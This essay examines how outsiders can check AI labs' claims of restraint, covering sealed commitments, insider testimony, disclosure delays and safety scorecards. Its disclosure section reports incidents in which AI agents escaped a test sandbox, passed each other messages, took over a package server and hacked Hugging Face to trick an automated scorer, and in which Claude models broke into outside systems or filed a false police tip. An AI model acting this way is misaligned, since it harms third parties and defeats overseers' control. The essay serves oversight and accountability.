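Sometimes a lab can't publish proof of its restraint without causing the harm it says it wants to prevent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

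The public has some reason to believe that the findings exist. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December. Together, the three bodies had found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

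But the government and the labs are not independent sources. The labs say they consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the later statements as a coordinated attempt to calm fears. Outsiders don't know whether officials tested the findings themselves or relied on the labs. They also don't know how serious the weaknesses are, because neither the labs nor the agencies named an affected algorithm.

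Normally, some of this would be easy to check. In July, Anthropic published attacks on two cryptographic systems. Green (2026) explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that a complete attack is very simple to verify, because the lab can hand over the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. If an attack only saves an attacker time, experts may have to study a formal proof and check that it proves the right thing.

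Handing over code would be reckless if the attack worked on systems that people rely on. Instead, an independent cryptographer could set the lab a challenge, such as a message to decrypt, which the lab could solve without revealing its method. A public demonstration would still tell attackers which kind of cryptography to study, so it would have to be done in private, and the public would have to trust the cryptographer.

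The labs also gave up less by withholding these findings than a lab gives up by not releasing a model. A company that published a way to break the internet's security would win some fame, but it would probably anger its customers and anger the government even more. A lab that didn't care about safety would therefore have withheld the findings too, so withholding them is very weak evidence that either company is sincere, even if it was the right thing to do.

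The labs also withhold the information from only some people. The US government has at least some of it, and one of that government's agencies breaks other countries' codes. Someone who worries about criminals will find this acceptable, but someone in a country that American intelligence agencies spy on may not think the labs have held anything back.

Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the reason it gave. It published the July attacks, which affected no systems in actual use, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A lab concerned about safety would publish harmless findings and withhold harmful ones. Hiding or publishing everything would be harder to defend on safety grounds.

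### How a lab could make restraint easier to check

Early outside testing is the best way to establish that a withheld model exists and is as capable as the lab says. The AI Security Institute did this for Mythos Preview. A lab could also let evaluators test models it has no plans to release, and ask the evaluators to record who inside the company uses each one.

A lab could make a sealed record of a delay or a secret finding. It would write down its training schedule or describe the discovery, then add random text so that nobody could guess the contents. It would run this file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The lab would publish the fingerprint immediately and the file once it was safe. Anyone could then run the published file through the same function, and if the lab had changed even a comma, the fingerprints would not match.

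A sealed record proves that the lab wrote something by a certain date, but not that it was true. A lab could also seal five different schedules and later reveal the one that made it look most patient. To prevent this, it would have to number its records and promise to open all of them. If Anthropic and OpenAI had sealed dated accounts of their cryptographic discoveries, outsiders could eventually check whether they had told the government as "promptly" as they say.

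Telling a regulator beforehand serves much the same purpose when the details have to stay secret for years. Suppose a lab tells a state office in September that it will start a training run in November, then announces in November that it has postponed the run until January. The office can confirm that the original plan existed. It could also ask for the evidence, and the lab would take a legal risk by lying. If the lab announces the delay only after it has begun, the office has no earlier plan to compare with the announcement.

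Finally, a lab could publish its criteria for release. Anthropic has said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, not because its scaling policy required it to. It could also have promised to sell the model once independent testers had spent 200 hours failing to get past its safeguards. If it then sold the model before the testers had finished, or withheld it long after they had failed, outsiders would know that something other than the stated danger had influenced the decision.

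The same applies to the training run Anthropic has postponed until January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. If Anthropic published that standard, outsiders could ask in January whether the company had met it or had only waited six weeks.

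## Weighing the word of insiders and personal contacts

Outsiders can rarely confirm why a lab held something back, so many ask someone who knows the people in charge. Much of the confidence in safety-motivated labs has spread through friends, former colleagues, funders and regulars on the same forums. Such testimony ranges from almost worthless to better evidence than anything a lab publishes.

### When vouching is good evidence

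People who vouch for a lab are most credible when they saw what they describe, were free to say otherwise, and would lose something by being wrong. An engineer who watched an executive cancel a launch over a failed safety test knows something outsiders don't. Her account is more credible if she has also criticised the company and kept her job, and if colleagues who were there would contradict a false story.

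Someone who knows a lab's leader well can still be a weak source on her motives. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wanted a good outcome for humanity and was "not there to make money". Karnofsky is her husband, so he knows her far better than any journalist does, and he may well be right. But almost any husband would say this in public whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. When he later joined Anthropic, Fortune (2025) pointed out that this put three close family members in influential roles there.

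Carlsmith's testimony is more informative because he included doubts that a flatterer would have left out. When he announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that the company had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that he wished he were more confident it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. His judgement that the world is better off with Anthropic in it deserves more weight because he published these doubts with it. But he had not yet started work there, so he was mostly relying on what he knew as an outsider with good contacts.

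### Counting conversations instead of people

Suppose a friend would vouch for a lab with probability 0.8 if it is sincere and 0.4 if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If five such friends vouch for the lab, each from separate experience, the ratios multiply to 2⁵, or 32. Someone who started at even odds should be 97% confident that the lab is sincere. If all five are relying on one conversation with the chief executive, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the figure is 67%.

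Usually the listener doesn't know whether the five friends share a source. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do. If the lab is sincere, the probability that all five vouch for it is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.8, about 0.56. If the lab is not sincere, the probability is the average of 0.4⁵ and 0.4, about 0.21. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.7, so the listener should be 73% confident that the lab is sincere. Friends who share a source will always agree, so their agreement is partly a sign that they share one.

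It therefore helps to ask each friend how they know, because two friends who had separate conversations give better evidence than ten who read the same post.

### Why favourable insiders are easy to find

People who lose faith in a lab tend to leave it. A sincere lab and an insincere one might each hire 100 people, then lose 10 and 60 of them, respectively, to disillusionment. An outsider who asks the remaining staff will hear praise at both labs and be unable to tell them apart. Choosing names from an old staff list would work better, because 90% of the people on the sincere lab's list would speak well of it, compared with 40% at the insincere lab.

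Staff who stay usually own shares. Carlsmith accepted equity in Anthropic, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but conceded that some risk of bias remained. Another employee, commenting on his post, wrote that equity hardly affected their decisions and that they thought they were biased far more by their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and their reluctance to hurt people's feelings. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both points seem right, so an insider who gave up every share would still not be neutral.

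Even employees who plan to give their money away have a reason to hope Anthropic does well, and so do the charities expecting the gifts. According to the same comments, the company adds three shares for each one that its earlier employees donate, on up to half of their equity, so someone who donates $1 million of stock can direct $4 million to charity.

Some insiders can't say what they know because they signed agreements that forbid it. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had asked departing employees to sign severance agreements that barred them from criticising the company and from mentioning the ban. OpenAI's similar terms had come to light two months earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that such terms conflicted with the company's mission and that it was removing them. He said that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not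 enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose them. Habryka disputed that they had been unclear, and a former employee, Neel Nanda, said his own had explicitly forbidden disclosure, though Anthropic had since released him.

Until then, an outsider who noticed that few former staff complained about Anthropic could not have known how many were free to complain. Silence can be hard to interpret even without a ban. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. But he also said he would not feel obliged to speak up whenever he disagreed with the company, so his silence on a controversy doesn't necessarily mean he agrees with it.

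Finally, most insiders have direct knowledge mainly of their own team. A safety researcher may have excellent evidence about how Anthropic runs its experiments but learn about its lobbying from the same company messages as everyone else. One participant in the LessWrong argument over Mikhail Samin's post pointed out that safety staff spend most of their time doing their jobs and would need much more time to judge whether their leaders were behaving badly over a state bill. When such a person says that the company can be trusted, outsiders should ask whether that judgment covers the whole company or only the person's own team.

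### The private assurances about the frontier

The best-known dispute over personal testimony about a lab concerns whether Anthropic's leaders promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. It became heated in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern then described a conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. In 2025 Samin added that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh was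 an executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had also invested in Anthropic. Samin relied on unnamed sources, so readers can't tell whether Singh's impression came from a separate conversation.

Other recollections were less reliable. Samin first included an unnamed employee's remark about staying just behind the leaders, then removed it because it was another person's approximate memory of what the employee had said. A commenter remembered an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied saying this.

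The written record is vaguer than the private accounts. In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities and would be thoughtful about demonstrating them. In a podcast that month, Amodei said that labs shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than those of other organisations. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors about plans for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The plan doesn't contradict what Gwern heard, because a lab can build a model without releasing it, but nobody in the dispute produced a written promise to stay behind.

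Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that he looked into the company's strategy before joining and never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He understood the plan was to think carefully about when to release models. He attributed the other accounts to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Another participant, who had spoken to more of the people involved, offered to bet against that explanation. Some employees said at a party that holding back might have been a general aim for a while but was never an explicit commitment. Other defenders suspected wishful thinking about what kind of lab Anthropic was, or argued that Claude 3 had not advanced the frontier by much.

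Moskovitz and Gwern both reported what Amodei told people, and they are unlikely to have misheard him in the same way by chance. They are not fully independent, since Gwern wrote 17 months after the conversation and already knew what Moskovitz believed. Still, their accounts are fairly good evidence that Amodei left serious people expecting Anthropic to hold back its releases. But both accounts relied on Amodei's description of his own plans, so a third or fourth listener would have added little evidence about what Anthropic would actually do.

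Hubinger's account is some evidence that the company had no firm policy, because a prospective employee asking about strategy would probably have heard of one. It is much weaker evidence about what Amodei told investors. The accounts are consistent if Amodei described an intention and some of his listeners took it as a promise. He would still bear some blame in that case, since people raising money have a duty to notice when an investor is relying on a misunderstanding. Any of the listeners could have prevented most of the dispute by sending Amodei a short email afterwards to say what they had understood and ask whether it was right.

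### Anthropic's friends in the safety community

Many of Anthropic's early supporters already knew its founders. Turing Post describes the company's strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and notes that prominent members such as Jaan Tallinn invested. A critic on the movement's forum argued that this community had made the same mistake three times, with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the critic's account, founders who worried about safety each time won over like-minded engineers and donors, then came to depend on large technology companies for money and computers. The critic thought supporters should have paid less attention to what Anthropic's founders said and more to their record at OpenAI, where several had led the rapid scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

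FTX is a painful precedent for relying on personal trust. Many effective altruists knew its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and trusted him until the exchange collapsed in 2022, after which he went to prison for fraud. Habryka wrote afterwards that he was only marginally better at distinguishing the character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's. He was admitting the limits of his own judgement and did not accuse Anthropic of fraud.

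Defenders can reply that people learn someone's character through close acquaintance. Friends and colleagues see whether a person admits mistakes, keeps small promises and treats junior staff decently, none of which appears in public filings. It would be strange to ignore the people who know a lab's leaders best and rely on strangers who have read their essays. The founders' friends could also have been right about them in 2021, even if the company has since disappointed some of those friends.

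Friends are worth listening to about how someone has behaved, but there is less reason to accept their forecasts. Anthropic's founders had never run a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so nobody had seen how they would behave in that position. A participant in another LessWrong discussion made a similar point, that the staff's integrity might be real but not enough to withstand the pressures on them.

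Friends also tend to compare a lab's leaders with their rivals. The pseudonymous blogger ratorthodox, in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, imagines several companies that summon beings from other dimensions through portals. One sometimes lobbies to regulate the portals, so it looks sensible beside the others, but the right reaction would be to ask why any of this is legal. Someone who calls Anthropic's leaders reasonable may mean only that they are more reasonable than their competitors. The comparison matters to someone choosing between labs, but it doesn't settle whether any of them should be building the technology.

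### What former staff say

Former staff who criticise a lab often speak against their own interest, since they may lose friends, references and the value of their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. Few people would do that over a concern they had made up, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people can be wrong about how dangerous a company is.

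Other departures are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Anthropic's own founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about its direction, according to Fortune, and then built a competitor. Their criticisms may be fair, but people who move to a rival benefit if outsiders believe their old employer was careless. Former employees may also be angry about a lost argument or promotion, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Specific claims are easier to assess than general verdicts. For example, other members of a team can confirm or deny a former colleague's claim that the company never delivered the computing power it had promised them.

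Outsiders can also learn something from an employee's decision to stay, if they know what would make that employee leave. During the argument over Samin's post, an Anthropic employee wrote that they had written down the conditions under which they would resign in protest. A reader asked whether losing trust in the leaders' integrity was one of them, and whether outsiders could therefore infer that the leaders had never lied about anything substantial, since the employee still worked there. That inference would be reasonable only if the employee were well placed to discover such a lie and would actually resign over it.

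Another participant thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were secretly pursuing profit and deceiving their staff, because the company employed so many of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. This is a good argument against a conspiracy but a weaker one against gradual drift, because staff who hear a sensible explanation for each small change may never resign.

### Questions for anyone who vouches

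An outsider who hears that a lab deserves trust can ask the person vouching:

- What did you see or hear yourself, and what are you repeating from someone else?
- Who else was there, and did the other people who told me this learn it from the same person?
- Which part of the lab do you know, and when did you last see it from the inside?
- Have you ever criticised the lab in public, and what happened when you did?
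- What would you, your family, your employer or the causes you support gain if the lab did well?
- Are you free to tell me bad news about it? Someone under a secret agreement may be unable to answer, but most people who are free will simply say yes.
- Did the lab's leaders tell you what they intended or what they promised, and would they confirm it in writing?
- What would make you withdraw your support, and will you tell people if it happens?

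## Allowing for the delay before conduct comes to light

People who vouch for a lab can tell outsiders only what they have learned so far. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology, and that OpenAI told its staff and board that April. The public found out on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. Someone checking OpenAI's security record in June 2024 would have found no mention of the breach.

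The disclosure lag is the time between a lab's conduct and the public's learning of it. Because of this lag, a lab's clean record today may leave out conduct that has not yet become public.

### Eleven cases

The table counts each lag up to the first public report, although important details often came later.

| Conduct | When it happened | When the public learned | Lag | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
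| OpenAI lobbied to loosen the EU's AI Act | September 2022 | 20 June 2023 | About 9 months | Press, using freedom of information requests |
| A hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024 | More than 14 months | Press |
| OpenAI withheld computing power it had promised to a safety team | From July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | Up to 10 months | Press, from anonymous insiders |
| OpenAI's chief scientist sent directors a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2025 | About 2 years | Lawsuit |
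| OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it | Start unknown | 17 May 2024 | Unknown | Press |
| Anthropic asked some departing staff for a similar promise | Start unknown | July 2024 | Unknown | An outsider with private information |
| Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for contractors | From May 2025 | 14 August 2026 | About 15 months | Own report |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | About 8 months | Own report |
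| Other Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Up to 4 months | Own report |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 8 to 10 days | Victim, then own report |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 12 weeks | Own report |

It can be hard to date a breach. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people who said the team never received close to that. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the 20% would come evenly or mostly in the last year. OpenAI might therefore have been able to claim for a long time that it would still keep its promise.

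The table has no cases involving Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but this is poor evidence that they behave better. Journalists have investigated OpenAI intensively, and Anthropic publishes long reports about its own lapses. A lab that attracts less attention and publishes less would have fewer entries even if it behaved worse.

### Noticing and telling

Two labs that take equally long to disclose a problem can have very different faults. One may have been slow to notice the problem, which suggests weak monitoring, while the other knew about it early and delayed reporting it, which may suggest a lack of candour.

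The false police tip came to light late mostly because Anthropic was slow to notice it. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover this. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so without Anthropic's report they would probably never have known about it.

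OpenAI knew about its 2023 breach by April of that year but told neither the public nor the FBI. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and that the theft did not threaten national security, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. That may be a fair reason not to alarm customers, but outsiders who wanted to judge OpenAI's security lacked one of the most relevant facts for more than a year.

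### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved both kinds of delay. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to copy four private code repositories.

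Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI wrote as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI realised it was looking at the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

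OpenAI took one day, measured from that realisation, but some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, so they took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack began the next day.

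OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp how significant the message board was at the time, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It isn't obvious when a company "knows" something that a few of its employees have seen. If an outsider counts from when the first employee noticed the message board to when OpenAI's staff described it at a security conference on 5 August, the lag is about two months.

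### Early accounts that changed

A case can also look different once more details emerge. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later found that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) also reports that METR counted 700 agents in the attack, when people had earlier believed that one or two were involved.

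Anthropic had to correct itself too. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins by the company's models as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this excuse after finding that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

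Anthropic said its first claims were too strong because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Outsiders should probably accept some overstatement in return for early disclosure, since they can correct an account only once they have it. They should treat the first report as good evidence that something happened and weaker evidence of why.

### Which channels are fast

Victims can reveal a problem quickly and without the lab's permission, but only if they notice it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days after it ended. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

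Users can be quick to notice conduct that affects a product. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a policy of secretly limiting how useful the model was for AI research. Anthropic dropped the policy while the model was still new, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

A lab can report its own conduct within days of discovering it. Anthropic found its three break-ins within a day of starting to look, told the victims three days later, and published three days after that. But the lab decides whether to look and whether to publish. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

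Evaluators can publish quickly when they run the tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Evaluators who study a lab's records depend more on its consent. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI for information about the warning signs in May and June. METR had wider access to Anthropic, but it still took from August to November to reveal how close the company's research speed was to doubling.

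Journalists with inside sources don't need the lab's consent, but their sources take risks. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. OpenAI's exit agreement banned former staff from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging the ban, according to a Vox article quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that, six days after the Vox article appeared, the company told former staff it would not take back their shares. The agreements probably also delayed the disclosure of unrelated matters by keeping people quiet.

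Freedom of information requests reveal only what a lab has told a public body, and someone has to think of making them. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used them to obtain a paper in which OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and opposed an amendment that could have brought tools like ChatGPT under the AI Act's strictest rules. By the time the paper became public, Altman had spent a month touring capitals to call for regulation. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views.

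Lawsuits can force a lab to produce documents and sworn testimony it would never volunteer, but they are slow and require an opponent with money and a legal claim. The memo about Altman became public through a case brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. Few internal disputes at labs will attract such a determined opponent.

### Why the average lag is too short

The nine known lags in the table average about ten months. The true average is almost certainly longer, because the table includes only cases that have already come to light. As of early December 2026, any case in the table from July has a lag of at most five months. If other conduct from July takes two years to come out, it won't raise the average until 2028.

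This also makes the delays appear to be getting shorter. The four dated cases from 2022 and 2023 took between nine months and two years to come to light, while the four from 2026 took eight months or less. Labs may have become more open, since they reported most of the recent cases themselves. But the table can't establish this, because any 2026 cases with longer delays are still missing from it.

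The error can be large. Suppose that a lab misbehaves at a steady rate, that every case eventually comes out, and that a hidden case is equally likely to come out in any given month, however old it is. If the true average lag is 12 months, someone who averages the lags of cases that occurred in the past year and have already come out will get only about 3.4 months.

On the same assumptions, an outsider can estimate what share of recent conduct is already public. If L is the average lag in months, the chance that a case from *a* months ago has come out is 1 − e^(−a/L). Averaging this over the last T months gives:

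share revealed = 1 − (L/T)(1 − e^(−T/L))

If cases take an average of 3 months to become public, 75% of the past year's cases are already public. That share falls to 37% if the average lag is 12 months, and to 21% if it is 24 months. An outsider who estimated the lag at 3.4 months when it was actually 12 would think that 73% of the year's cases had come out, about twice the true share.

The formula also helps outsiders judge a clean record. Suppose a lab did three bad things in the past year, each coming to light independently of the others. With an average lag of 12 months, there is a 25% chance that none is public yet. With an average lag of 3 months, the chance is 1.5%. A year without scandal is therefore strong evidence of good conduct only if outsiders have reason to believe that misconduct comes to light quickly.

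Real cases won't follow the formula exactly. Some never come out, and if only half ever do, the share revealed falls by half too. Serious cases may come out sooner because they have more victims, or later because the lab tries harder to hide them. A short lag makes sense for conduct that customers would notice, and a much longer one for boardroom arguments.

### Dating a verdict and reopening it

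Anyone who publishes a judgement of a lab should give the date of the latest evidence and the period the judgement covers. "On what was public by 5 December 2026, this lab kept its security promises during 2024" is much safer than "this lab keeps its security promises". If cases take 12 months on average to become public, 86% of those from two years ago should be public, compared with 22% from three months ago.

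Labs' own reports need the same allowance for delay. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. Mowshowitz remarked that a gap of this length would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Apart from the leak, the public learned of Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it.

A reviewer should also revisit the verdict regularly, perhaps every six months. Each review needs to cover the old period as well as the new one, because much of what emerges in 2027 will be about 2025 and 2026. Some events justify an earlier review, such as a court releasing documents, a lab freeing former staff from secrecy agreements, or a senior safety researcher resigning.

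Outsiders can allow less time for conduct to come to light if somebody has searched for it properly. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and missed one break-in. The company found it in August while gathering files for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This is better evidence than a mere absence of reports, though Anthropic ran the search itself and used Claude to review the transcripts that looked suspicious.

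### Making disclosure worth it

A lab that discovers an embarrassing incident can report it or hope that nobody finds out. Let R be the cost of reporting it, H the cost if someone else exposes it later, and p the probability of that happening. A lab that considers only its own interests will report the incident if:

R < p × H

Suppose the lab would lose 100 if exposed and has a 40% chance of being exposed, so that its average loss from staying silent is 40. The lab will report if it would lose 25 by doing so, but not if angry customers, critics and regulators raise that loss to 60. A long delay before exposure makes silence still more attractive, especially to a lab that wants to sell shares before the news comes out.

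Outsiders can improve these incentives by punishing concealment more than the incident itself. They can also make exposure more likely by protecting whistleblowers and giving evaluators access. And they can avoid treating a lab's admissions as a measure of its misconduct. Anthropic itself reported four of the cases in the table, while a rival that never looked for such problems would have had none to report.

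Leniency for labs that confess should be limited, because a lab that could cancel the penalty for a serious harm by confessing would have less reason to prevent it. The people a lab hurt should get the same compensation whether the lab confessed or was found out, and a lab that hid the facts should pay an extra penalty. Confessing to the most serious conduct will therefore always be expensive, so outsiders can't rely on labs to confess and need a high chance of exposure instead.

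A lab deserves less credit for an admission if the facts were likely to come out anyway. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is weak evidence of candour, because the victim had already gone public and was investigating. Anthropic's July report is stronger evidence, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic gained something from the comparison with OpenAI, though, and its report listed several ways its own incidents differed. The false police tip would probably never have come out, but admitting it carried little risk because it had done almost no damage.

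Mowshowitz gave Anthropic similar credit for the lapses it volunteered in the August Risk Report, provided that it had not left out worse ones.

A reporting deadline would make that easier to judge. In September, Anthropic promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. If it commits to publishing a report within, say, 30 days of discovering an incident, an embedded evaluator could compare the dates in the company's internal records with the dates of its reports. Outsiders would then learn how long the company takes to disclose incidents, including those nobody else would have found.

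## Reaching a verdict without favouring what is easy to see

After outsiders date their evidence about a lab, they have to combine it into a judgement. In doing so they are prone to observability bias, which is giving conditions weight because they are easy to check rather than because they matter. Someone who can see that a lab publishes safety reports but knows nothing about its security will tend to judge it by the reports, although a theft could do far more harm than a missing report.

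Judges can make this mistake without noticing, because leaving a condition out of an average gives it a weight of zero. They may also replace a condition with something easier to check. The Future of Life Institute did this openly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on leading AI companies. It could rarely find out what companies invest in protecting their model weights, so it looked instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a lab could test carefully whether its model can hack other people and still guard the model itself badly.

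### How labs respond to being judged

Labs know which conditions outsiders can see, and they may shift their effort towards those. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. If the employer pays generously for the measurable tasks, and the tasks compete for the workers' time, the workers neglect the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill pupils for the test and do less to encourage curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the job accurately.

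Suppose a lab divides 100 safety staff between visible work, such as writing reports, and hidden work, such as monitoring its internal models. The benefit of each kind of work is the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less than the one before. An equal split gives the largest total benefit, about 14.1. But if praise from outsiders makes visible work worth three times as much to the lab, it will put 90 people on visible work and 10 on hidden work. Outsiders who follow only the visible work would see it improve by about a third and think the lab was getting safer, even though the total benefit had fallen by 11%, to 12.6.

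Rewarding a lab for visible work draws effort away from its unseen work only when the two compete. A lab can't publish honest test results without running the tests, so outsiders who reward it for publishing them also reward some work they can't see.

### What scorecards do with missing information

Several groups publish scorecards of AI companies, and each has to decide how to score missing information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit research group. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave 0% for anything a framework did not mention.

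That method is fair for grading a document but less reliable for grading a company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that has strong practices but has written little down, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a lab could earn credit for having danger thresholds even if it had set them too high to be useful.

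In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also gave companies zero where they had disclosed nothing. Sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from the companies' own public documents. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights as promised and still score zero because it had published nothing about it. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

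The average score for protecting weights was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that is too high for the individual scores it describes.) The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or visual models got those points automatically. The gap between the two averages is therefore weak evidence of which promise the companies took more seriously.

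Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had a better reason to give no points for undisclosed information, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure itself. They scored 13 companies on 100 items. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, shows a score of 0 for the item on the sources of user data in OpenAI's training. IBM scored highest, but this doesn't make it the safest developer, since a company can earn points by disclosing how much water it used to train a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but only nine of the 100 items were unchanged, so stricter questions may explain some of the fall.

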